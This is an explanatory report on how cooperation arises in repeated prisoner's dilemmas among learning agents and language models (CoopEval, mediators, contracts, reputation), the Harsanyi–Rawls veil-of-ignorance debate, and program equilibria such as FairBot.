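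The researchers mapped which agents chose which partners to find out why a single observer made such a difference. Without observers, an agent chose only 1.5 different partners per episode on average, because it kept returning to those it knew. If one of those partners changed strategy, the agent's records became unreliable. Most agents ended up defecting and concentrated their choices on the few unconditional cooperators, each of which was chosen by about nine different agents per episode.

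With observers, agents chose an average of 4.26 partners. Each agent watched about one game per round, which gave it two more up-to-date records. Tit-for-tat players could find other cooperators and retaliate against an agent for defecting against someone else. Defection became less profitable, and tit-for-tat became the most common strategy.

In a larger population of 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85 per cent with one observer, but adding a second brought it back above 90 per cent. Raising the exploration rate from 0.01 to 0.05 kept cooperation below 80 per cent, because more agents became unconditional cooperators, which do nothing to discourage defectors.

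Knowing who an opponent is can make cooperation less likely. In another experiment, Son and colleagues let their 32 agents choose partners and, in some populations, showed them each opponent's identity. When agents could otherwise see only an opponent's last move, adding its identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30 per cent. Defectors could pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When agents could see the last five or ten moves as well as the identity, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent, and the difference from populations without identities was no longer statistically significant.

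Partner choice can also lead cooperators to cluster together, as it did in Ren and Zeng (2024), *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement*. Learners on a grid chose which of their four neighbors to play, and a game took place only if both agreed. They learned to avoid defectors. Training used each learner's own payoffs and also how well each move was doing across the population.

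Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed selfish learners with agents that had moral aims. For example, some received a reward of 5 for cooperating with any partner, and others a penalty of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Some types of moral agent steered the selfish ones toward cooperation.

### Reputation in place of memory

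Kandori also studied communities in which players carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. He proved that if the labels change according to a suitable rule, a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Players then don't need to remember their partners, because the labels record the relevant history.

Suppose each player is either good or bad, and everyone can see which. The rule is to cooperate with good players and defect against bad ones. Players are good in the next round if they follow the rule in this one, and bad if they break it. A player who cooperates with a good partner gives up 1 point now but earns 3 more in the next round, because the next partner will then cooperate instead of defecting. Players therefore gain by following the rule if 3δ ≥ 1, however many of them there are. With a bad partner, following the rule means defecting, which already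 earns 1 point more than cooperating.

| Partners | What players know | Smallest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The same one every round (grim trigger) | Their shared history | 1/3 |
| Random, 4 players (contagion) | Own experience only | 0.54 |
| Random, 30 players (contagion) | Own experience only | about 0.78 |
| Random, any number (labels) | Partner's current label | 1/3 |

The label has to distinguish justified from unjustified defection. If it recorded only a player's last move, anyone who punished a bad partner would be labelled bad too, gaining 1 point and then losing 3. Tit-for-tat's threat is not credible for the same reason. Leung and colleagues' agents relied on such a simple record, and may have cooperated anyway because they could avoid known defectors instead of punishing them.

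A community doesn't have to check every move. If inspectors check a random fraction m of moves and treat the rest as good, the condition becomes 3δm ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, checking about 37 per cent of moves is enough. Longer penalties would allow fewer checks.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, proved a general limit for communities in which everyone sees the same imperfect information. If the information produced over the expected length of the game is very small relative to the number of players, the players can do little better than if they ignored the future. If the information exceeds the number of players by a large enough margin, random checks can support a folk theorem. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of players.

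### What false reports do

False reports weaken the incentive to cooperate, even if everyone sees the same ones. Suppose a fraction e of labels are wrong. Following the rule then raises a player's chance of being labelled good from e to 1 − e, so the condition for cooperation becomes 3δ(1 − 2e) ≥ 1. With one label in ten wrong, δ must be at least 0.42, and players cooperate 90 per cent of the time. If a third of labels are wrong, the condition fails however patient the players are.

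The damage is much greater if each player keeps a private opinion of everyone else. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Ben is bad and defects against him. Cara, who knows that Ben is good, concludes that Ann is bad. Dan, who also believes that Ben is bad, thinks Ann was right to defect. The disagreement about Ben has led to one about Ann, and the players' later moves will create more.

Suppose everyone watches every game and applies the good-and-bad rule, but each judgment has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Two observers who agree about Ben will usually agree about Ann, and two who disagree about Ben will usually disagree about her. If a is the chance that two observers agree about a player, its value in the next round is

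0.9802a + 0.0198(1 − a).

If a starts at full agreement, it falls to about 75 per cent after 17 rounds and eventually to 50 per cent. The cooperation rate falls with it to 50 per cent, the same rate that two tit-for-tat players reach when they make mistakes. Rarer errors slow the decline, but it still ends at 50 per cent.

By then players also no longer have an incentive to cooperate, because half the observers will approve whichever move they make. A shared public record prevents this breakdown, because observers who all see the same false entry still agree about who deserves cooperation.

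## Language-model agents in repeated dilemmas

A Q-learner learns only from the payoffs it receives, so calling its moves "A" and "B" instead of "cooperate" and "defect" changes nothing. A language model receives the rules as text, and its training data almost certainly included many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. It can play sensibly from the first round, but the wording of the game may affect its moves as much as the payoffs do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on whether the game was presented as diplomacy or as an interaction with a casual friend.

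During a game, a language model adapts only to the record of play in its input. The sequence models trained against varied co-players adapt in the same way, but they learned only from the game itself.

### How forgiving the earlier models were

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested three models released in 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They told each model to get as many points as possible in the long run, then had it play 100-round games against an opponent that cooperated with a fixed probability, whatever the model did. When quizzed on the rules and the record of play, the models answered most types of question correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

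None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and seldom retaliated against opponents that defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless its opponent always cooperated.

Forgiving opponents like these doesn't raise a model's score, because they don't reciprocate. The experiment therefore measured how much defection the models tolerated, not whether they would cooperate to score higher.

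*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) included games between GPT-4 and an agent that defected once and then cooperated. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites that paper, among others, as evidence that language models, like people, are slow to trust again after a betrayal.

### Six newer models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, using the same six players for each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The newest of these models came out in late 2025, so the results may not hold for models released since.

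The models played four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.
- **Public goods game:** three players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own contribution.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
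- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The prompts left out the game's name and labeled the moves A0, A1 and so on. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. The models gave a probability for each move, and a program then picked a move at random using those probabilities.

In the repetition condition, a model kept the same partner, was shown the last three rounds and was told there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. In the reputation condition, it was given a random new partner each round and shown that partner's recent history. A fuller version of the reputation condition also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

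In principle, these two mechanisms give players equally good reasons to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point. If partners respond by defecting in the three rounds when they can see that defection, the player loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, whether it faces the same partner in all three rounds or a different one in each.

### How a mediator changes the game

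A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan all players know in advance. Suppose the mediator in the running game cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
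| **Row defects** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 points more if the other player also delegates. Players therefore have a reason to cooperate even if they will never meet again. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because a player gains nothing by delegating alone.

The mediator's plan has to protect a player who delegates alone. If the mediator also cooperated when only one player delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and the other player could exploit it by defecting.

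### How a contract changes the game

A contract attaches a payment to each move. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. In the running game the payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns a player 1 point more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any fine above 1 point would make cooperating earn more, because defecting gains 1 point without the contract. If both players defect, their fines cancel out.

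The contract takes effect only if everyone signs. A player who expects the other to sign prefers to sign too, because without the contract both would defect. Like binding common rules, mediators and contracts need an enforcer to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the fines.

In CoopEval, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues proved that some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives every player the payoff from mutual cooperation when the game includes a mediator, a contract, sufficiently long repetition or the fuller version of reputation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what the models will do.

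### How much the models cooperated

The next table shows how each mechanism did when every model played every other. A score of 0 means the players earned as much as they would if everyone defected, and a score of 1 means they earned as much as they would if everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, subtracting 1 from the average payoff gives the cooperation rate. The last column shows the score after selection for high payoffs.

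| Mechanism | Score in all four games | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 77% | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | 41% | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 36% | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 83% | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 84% | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Since the models' instructions were to maximize their own points in a single encounter, defection was the right answer.

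Earlier studies by Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. In CoopEval, Qwen3 and the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning defected too, so a lack of reasoning no longer seems to make a model cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

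Repetition raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 77 per cent. With these payoffs and an 80 per cent chance of another round, cooperating is worthwhile if at least one partner in four reciprocates. In the comparison of people with Q-learners, people cooperated 36 and 60 per cent of the time in the two games with thresholds closest to this one. The payoffs and procedures differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

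Contracts did best overall, although they barely beat mediators in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues report that 81 per cent of the contracts proposed in that game made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. Across the four games, at least one proposal usually won every player's approval, and a single good proposal was often enough.

Mediators did less well partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that one move was better whatever the others did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Under contracts, both versions of Gemini scored above 1, more than they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. This is possible because other players' payments can add to a model's payoff. Each combination of models played only three times, so small differences between models mean little.

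### When partners change

Language models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 77 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but 41 per cent or less with changing partners, although defecting was no more profitable. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet. If a partner had just defected, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

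One likely cause is that the models had no agreed way to tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. The fuller history could show the difference, but the models cooperated even less when they had it. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58 per cent of the models' explanations for their choices under reputation.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mechanisms work better when agents can easily see what has changed. Agents can read the new payments in a contract, but they have to interpret a history of play. He also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might have done better with a shared rule for judging past moves.

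Smaller and older models can instead cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When partners changed, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time.

### Selection for high scores

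Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned the most. The six models began with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the higher-scoring models grew over 1,000 steps. Axelrod had used a similar method to let successful programs spread.

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favored models that cooperated reliably with each other, and scores rose to almost 1. The simulation left out reputation because a model's score under that mechanism depends on a group of partners rather than on one opponent at a time.

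Selection changed only how common each model was, and the models did not learn. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models to score higher, or if someone introduced a model designed to exploit the others. Tewolde lists stronger and more exploitative agents as subjects of ongoing work.

### Why studies disagree

Other recent studies have found much more cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models written scenarios with the structure of various games. Both players cooperated in 2 to 98 per cent of its prisoner's dilemmas, depending on the model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated in practically every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning, whether they could see 80 earlier rounds or none.

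These studies differ in their models, their wording and the aims they give the players, and any of these could explain the gap. A single cooperation rate for "language models" would mean very little. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies by developer and by model generation.

### Are the models reciting a famous game?

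The main objection to these experiments is that a model may recognize the prisoner's dilemma and repeat what people usually write about it. Researchers can test this by changing the wording while keeping the payoffs the same.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models always or almost always cooperated when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs were on a different scale or the prompt didn't name the game. When the researchers changed the labels to "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two moves erratically. The smallest model cooperated 2 per cent of the time when the prompt named the game, but 100 per cent of the time when it presented the same payoffs as a neutral task.

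*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models defected more when every penalty was a tenth of its usual size, even though multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the best strategies. In the Vietnamese version with these small penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the payoffs and try to maximize its penalties.

CoopEval uses neutral labels, so models can't simply be responding to the word "cooperate", but they can still recognize the game. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash identified the unnamed game as a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from its payoffs alone. It then correctly calculated its expected payoff as 2q + 1 − p, where p was its own chance of cooperating and q the other player's, and chose p = 0. A model can evidently recognize the game and still do the calculation, although it might have given the same answer without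 calculating.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can't easily succeed by memorization against unfamiliar opponents that move partly at random. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. When an opponent switched strategy during a game, the models adjusted within a few rounds. These results show that models use the record of play, but they could also have picked up the standard advice to cooperate, and to retaliate if the other player defects, in training.

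A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a repeated dilemma in which cooperation strictly dominates defection, and classifies models by whether they follow the new payoffs or repeat the familiar answer. In the running game, raising R from 3 to 5 and S from 0 to 2 would make cooperation strictly dominant. The test is most informative for models that normally defect, because a model that always cooperates would pass without reading the payoffs.

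Language models may be able to learn to calculate their answers, even where existing models recite them. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on newly generated payoff tables, which they could not have memorized. After training, the models' answers stayed nearly consistent when the researchers reordered the moves or rescaled the payoffs.

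### Incentives or cues

CoopEval offers some evidence that the models it tested respond to incentives. The same models, with the same neutral labels, defected in a single encounter but mostly cooperated when the game was repeated or included mediators or contracts. When explaining their choices, they most often mentioned their own payoffs and what the other players were likely to do. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, classified these explanations, which may not reflect how the models actually made their choices.

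The contracts are stronger evidence, since the models had to propose payments for a game with particular payoffs. But they didn't need to calculate exactly, because any large enough fine makes cooperation the better choice.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 86, 77 and 84 per cent of the time when the stated chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. They may have ignored the stated chance, but cooperation is an equilibrium at all three values, so a player who understood the incentives could also have cooperated at each. Testing a chance below 0.5, where cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, would better distinguish these explanations.

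Under the simpler form of reputation, cooperation fell from 54 to 41 and then 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose, even though the incentive to cooperate became stronger. Some of this fall may come from the scoring, which gave later rounds more weight when the chance of continuing was higher. Every experiment ran for 15 rounds, and cooperation may already have broken down by the later ones.

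The clearest sign that models follow cues comes from a later experiment that Tewolde describes. Researchers told agents how similar their decisions were to the other player's. Agents generally cooperated more when the reported similarity was higher, and it made little difference whether the figure came from a meaningful comparison or was arbitrary.

A similar control for contracts would compare fines large enough to deter defection with fines that are too small. In the running game, a fine of 2 points makes cooperating better by 1 point, while a fine of half a point leaves defecting better by half a point. A model that responds to the incentives would cooperate only under the larger fine, while one that responds just to the presence of a contract would cooperate under both.

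## Drawing roles and rules by lot, and the veil of ignorance

A lottery can decide who fills which role or whose rule applies. Unlike a contract, it doesn't change the payoffs, and unlike a mediator, it doesn't move on a player's behalf. Whether it helps cooperation depends on what the players choose before the draw.

### Why hidden roles are not enough

Suppose two players must each pick a move in the running game before a coin decides who is the row player. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating in either role, so both still defect and get 1 point each.

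Drawing roles by lot doesn't remove the incentive to defect, even when the roles have different payoffs. If defecting gains the row player 1 point and the column player 2, a player with an even chance of either role gains 1.5 on average by defecting. A move that is better in every role is also better for someone who doesn't know which role they have.

The veil of ignorance matters only when the players choose something that determines both moves, such as a common rule. Choosing a common rule selects a single cell of the payoff table, while choosing a move selects only a row and leaves the column to the other player.

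Some theorists have argued that rational players can choose a move as if they were choosing a rule for both players. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace this argument to Rapoport in the 1960s. Two equally rational players in the same position should reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to an arithmetic problem. Each is then choosing between mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points, and mutual defection, which earns 1. Hofstadter later called this reasoning superrationality.

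The argument doesn't require the players to be perfectly alike. Let m be the probability that both make the same move. A player who reasons this way expects 3m from cooperating and m + 4(1 − m) from defecting, so it cooperates if m is at least 2/3. The usual objection is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. Hofstadter thought it was enough for players to know that they had similar abilities, a claim that Barasz and colleagues call controversial, to say the least.

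### Drawing the rule-maker or the roles

In the earlier invented case, two players who know their roles each write a binding rule, and a coin decides whose rule applies. Both write "I defect, you cooperate" and average 2 points.

This is better than the 1 point each would get without rules, but the dilemma remains at half its original size. A player who writes the selfish rule instead of "we both cooperate" gains 1 point and the other player loses 3, but only if the writer wins the toss. Averaged over the toss, the writer gains 0.5 and the other player loses 1.5. Choosing a rule is therefore a donation game with a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 1.5, still three times the cost.

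If a coin toss instead assigns the roles after the players have written their rules, both players prefer mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, to a rule that lets one role exploit the other, worth 2 on average, so it no longer matters whose rule applies.

The veil doesn't have to be perfect. If a player believes it will be the row player with probability w, the rule "row defects, column cooperates" is worth 4w to it. This exceeds the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation only when w is above 3/4, so a player can have a fairly good idea of its future role and still prefer mutual cooperation.

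Players have a reason to choose the cooperative rule behind the veil, but if nothing enforces it, they have no reason to follow it once they know their roles. Both then defect, and each gets a payoff of 1.

### Harsanyi and the average

The economist John Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance to argue that an impartial person should judge societies by their average well-being. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, credits William Vickrey with proposing the same idea in 1945, eight years before Harsanyi published his version.

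Harsanyi's argument starts from the claim that people judge a society impartially if they do so without knowing what position they would hold in it. He took this ignorance to mean an equal chance of every position. A rational person, he assumed, compares risky prospects by their expected utility, where utility is a number that represents the person's preferences. In a society of n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, that expectation is

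(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

which is the average. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that social welfare equals "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

In 1955 Harsanyi added that the observer must imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. This matters because people with different attitudes to risk can disagree even when none of them knows which role they will have. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between getting 3 dollars each and tossing a coin that gives one of them 8 dollars and the other nothing. Ann values every dollar equally, so she prefers the toss, which is worth 4 dollars on average. Ben values money by its square root, so he prefers the certain 3 dollars, which are worth 1.73 to him, to the toss, which is worth 1.41 on average.

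Harsanyi's observer would instead consider an equal chance of being Ann, with Ann's tastes, or Ben, with Ben's. This requires a common scale for their utilities, and every observer has to use the same one. Mongin argues that Harsanyi never justified assuming that all observers share a scale. Without that assumption, each observer arrives at a different weighted formula. Mongin concludes that the theorem cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality.

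### Rawls and the minimum

The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but he rejected Harsanyi's answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971; revised edition, 1999), Rawls reconstructs the case for average utility by imagining someone who must choose which of several societies to join. If this person is not averse to risk and assumes an equal chance of being anyone there, they will choose the society with the highest average utility.

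Rawls thought that people choosing the basic principles of their own society should be more cautious. They have no sound basis for estimating the odds. His own principles protect equal liberties and allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. These principles would guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum, leaving people little reason to gamble for more. Other principles might lead to outcomes people could not accept, such as a serious loss of liberty for the sake of greater benefits to society. In these conditions, Rawls considered maximin a sensible rule.

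The two approaches agree in the running game but differ when T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, is large enough. The table gives the average and lowest payoffs under each binding rule for T = 4 and T = 8.

| Rule | Average, T = 4 | Lowest, T = 4 | Average, T = 8 | Lowest, T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
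| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With T = 4, mutual cooperation has both the highest average payoff and the highest minimum. With T = 8, flipping a coin to decide who exploits whom gives each player an expected 4 points, so Harsanyi's observer chooses it over mutual cooperation. But the coin flip leaves one player with 0, so mutual cooperation is best under maximin, and even mutual defection ranks above the coin flip. The two criteria disagree once T exceeds 6, because one player exploiting the other then produces more total points than mutual cooperation.

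### How much risk is reasonable?

Harsanyi's approach allows people to be cautious with money, since Ben's utilities already reflect his reluctance to toss a coin for 8 dollars. If the 8 points in the table are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, an even chance of 8 or 0 is by definition as good as a certain 4. Choosing by maximin therefore requires more than ordinary caution. Rawls assumed a different measure of utility, based on the satisfaction of desire and not on choices involving risk. On that measure, people can agree about what each outcome is worth and still disagree about whether to gamble.

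Rawls himself discusses a hard case for maximin. One option gives either 0 or n, and the other gives either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because 1/n is more than 0. With n = 1,000, this means giving up a chance at 1,000 to avoid the risk of getting 0 instead of 0.001. The running game has a similar problem if T rises to 1,000. Each player's expected payoff from the coin flip is then 500, but maximin still selects 3 each.

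Rawls answers that the difference principle, the part of his theory that favours the worst off, applies to the basic institutions of a society, where equal liberties and fair opportunities would keep such extreme trade-offs from arising. This doesn't justify maximin as a general rule for games, where T can be any number, and it makes a two-player game a poor test of his theory.

According to Mongin, the weak point in Harsanyi's argument is the step from ignorance to equal chances. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has no reason to think them equal, and could accept the veil while using other probabilities. Neither this objection nor Rawls's claim that the odds are unknown applies when a real coin assigns the roles. The rest of Rawls's case depends on whether 3 points are enough to live on and whether 0 is intolerable, which can't be determined from the payoff table.

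Rawls (1974) later distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, calling them "two very different things" in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. Someone could therefore consider the coin flip a good bet and still think it unjust for one player to get 8 and the other 0.

Many other standards lie between the average and the minimum. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the dispute as a standoff, in which the argument for maximin is not compelling but adding up utilities is only one of many possibilities. Suppose a chooser gives weight v to the lowest payoff and 1 − v to the average. The coin flip then scores 4(1 − v) and mutual cooperation scores 3, so the chooser favours cooperation if v is more than a quarter.

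Maximin also needs a way to break ties. It ranks 1 point each and a result of 1 and 4 equally, although the second is better for one player and worse for neither. *Original position arguments* describes a lexical variant that compares the worst-off people first and, if they do equally well, the second worst off.

### Fairness before and after the draw

When T = 8, each player expects 4 from the coin flip and 3 from mutual cooperation. If maximin compares these expected payoffs instead of the final ones, it favors the coin flip, in agreement with Harsanyi. A supporter of maximin who rejects the coin flip must therefore hold that equal chances do not make up for unequal results.

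The average has the opposite problem, because it is the same whether or not a draw takes place. Naming Ann as the player who gets 8 points produces the same average as tossing a coin between Ann and Ben, though most people would consider the coin fairer. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a further lottery is unnecessary, since birth has already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone. Ben could still object, because he knows who he is and has no chance of getting the 8 points if Ann is simply named.

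Repeating the draw brings the two kinds of fairness closer together. If the players toss a new coin in each of 100 rounds, the chance that either of them averages less than 3 is only about 1 per cent. If they take turns instead, each averages exactly 4. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree most when a single draw decides everything.

### Why keep the agreement?

All these comparisons assume that the players will obey the rule they choose. With T = 8, the winner of the coin flip has no reason to break the agreement, but the loser gets 0 by cooperating and could get 1 by defecting. Rawls argued that people should not agree to principles whose results they might be unable to live with, and called the difficulty of keeping such agreements the strains of commitment. On this view, the chance of getting 0 is a reason to doubt that the agreement will last, as well as a reason to consider it unfair.

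The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people would acquire a disposition to keep agreements. A person with this disposition cooperates with others who seem to share it and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed only that people can judge each other's dispositions better than by guessing.

The running payoffs show how well they need to do it. Suppose a fraction r of the population has the disposition. Two such people recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a defector, the defector fools and exploits them with probability f, and otherwise both defect. The disposition earns at least as much as always defecting when

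p/f ≥ 1 + 1/(2r).

If half the population has the disposition, those who have it must recognize each other at least twice as often as defectors fool them. If only a tenth has it, they must recognize each other at least six times as often as defectors fool them.

Even when an agent benefits overall from having the disposition, acting on it in any one encounter yields one point less than defecting. An agent does best if it appears cooperative and then defects, so Gauthier's answer works only if the disposition is hard to fake and hard to abandon at the last moment. An agent that keeps learning from its payoffs may gradually abandon the disposition, because each defection that others fail to foresee gains it an extra point.

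The economist Ken Binmore considers cooperation in the single-shot dilemma irrational. In a passage from the 1980s that Barasz and colleagues quote, he wrote that rational behavior "should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". In the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), he treats social life as a repeated game. People behind the veil may choose only among that game's equilibria, so no one has a reason to break the rule they select.

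In the running example, repeated play cannot sustain the rule "row always defects, column always cooperates", because the column player would get 0 per round when it can secure 1 by defecting. If the players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain some unequal rules, including one that gives 1.5 to one player and 3.5 to the other. Players who don't yet know their roles value that rule at 2.5 and steady cooperation at 3, so they choose cooperation, which the threat of future retaliation then sustains without an outside enforcer.

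Binmore also argues that the result of the draw can't bind anyone. A player who dislikes its role can demand another toss, so an agreement lasts only if it is acceptable whichever way the coin falls. He concludes that people would agree on something like Harsanyi's solution if they had an outside enforcer, and on a more equal division, closer to Rawls's, if they didn't.

With T = 8 and repeated play, the players can take turns exploiting each other and punish any departure from this pattern with permanent defection. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now but 8 in the next round, and has no reason to defect if δ is at least 1/7. If a coin toss decides who exploits first, then at δ = 0.9 the winner gets a discounted total of 42.1 and the loser gets 37.9, compared with 30 each if both cooperate in every round.

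Binmore's solution does not help players who meet only once. It also identifies the equilibrium that people would choose, which learning agents may not reach on their own.

### Programs that read each other's code

Players who meet only once can still cooperate if each can see how the other will decide. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains the idea to Filan with a game in which each player either takes 1 for itself or gives the other player 3, which produces the payoffs used throughout this report.

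The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1 because it defects. The program works like a binding common rule, because it cooperates only when the same instructions govern both moves.

Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that players in other games can use similar programs to reach any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against the others. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the running game, since nobody gains by submitting a different program against one that always defects.

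Programs that cooperate only with identical code are also fragile. Filan and Oesterheld discuss two players who independently write the same program, except that one adds a space. Each program finds that the other is different and defects. Looser tests of the text can be easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

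Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof instead of comparing text. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its system of proof is sound, nobody can exploit it. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. Under this theorem, if a system can prove that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement.

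By FairBot's design, the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is true if it is provable. The proof system can prove this fact about FairBot, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The result doesn't depend on how the programmers wrote the code, and two FairBots can even use different proof systems, as long as those systems have enough in common.

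FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
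| Cooperate only with identical code | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

It may be impossible to prove what the other program will do if it is a large neural network. A program can instead run the other one to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other could go on forever. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When this program plays a copy of itself, the chain of simulations eventually ends with a program that cooperates, and every program above it copies that move.

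With ε = 0.1, two such programs need ten runs on average to reach a decision. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates one time in ten. In the running example, the other player has no reason to defect as long as ε is at most 2/3, which is also the limit on forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat. The two limits match because each simulation takes the place of a previous round.

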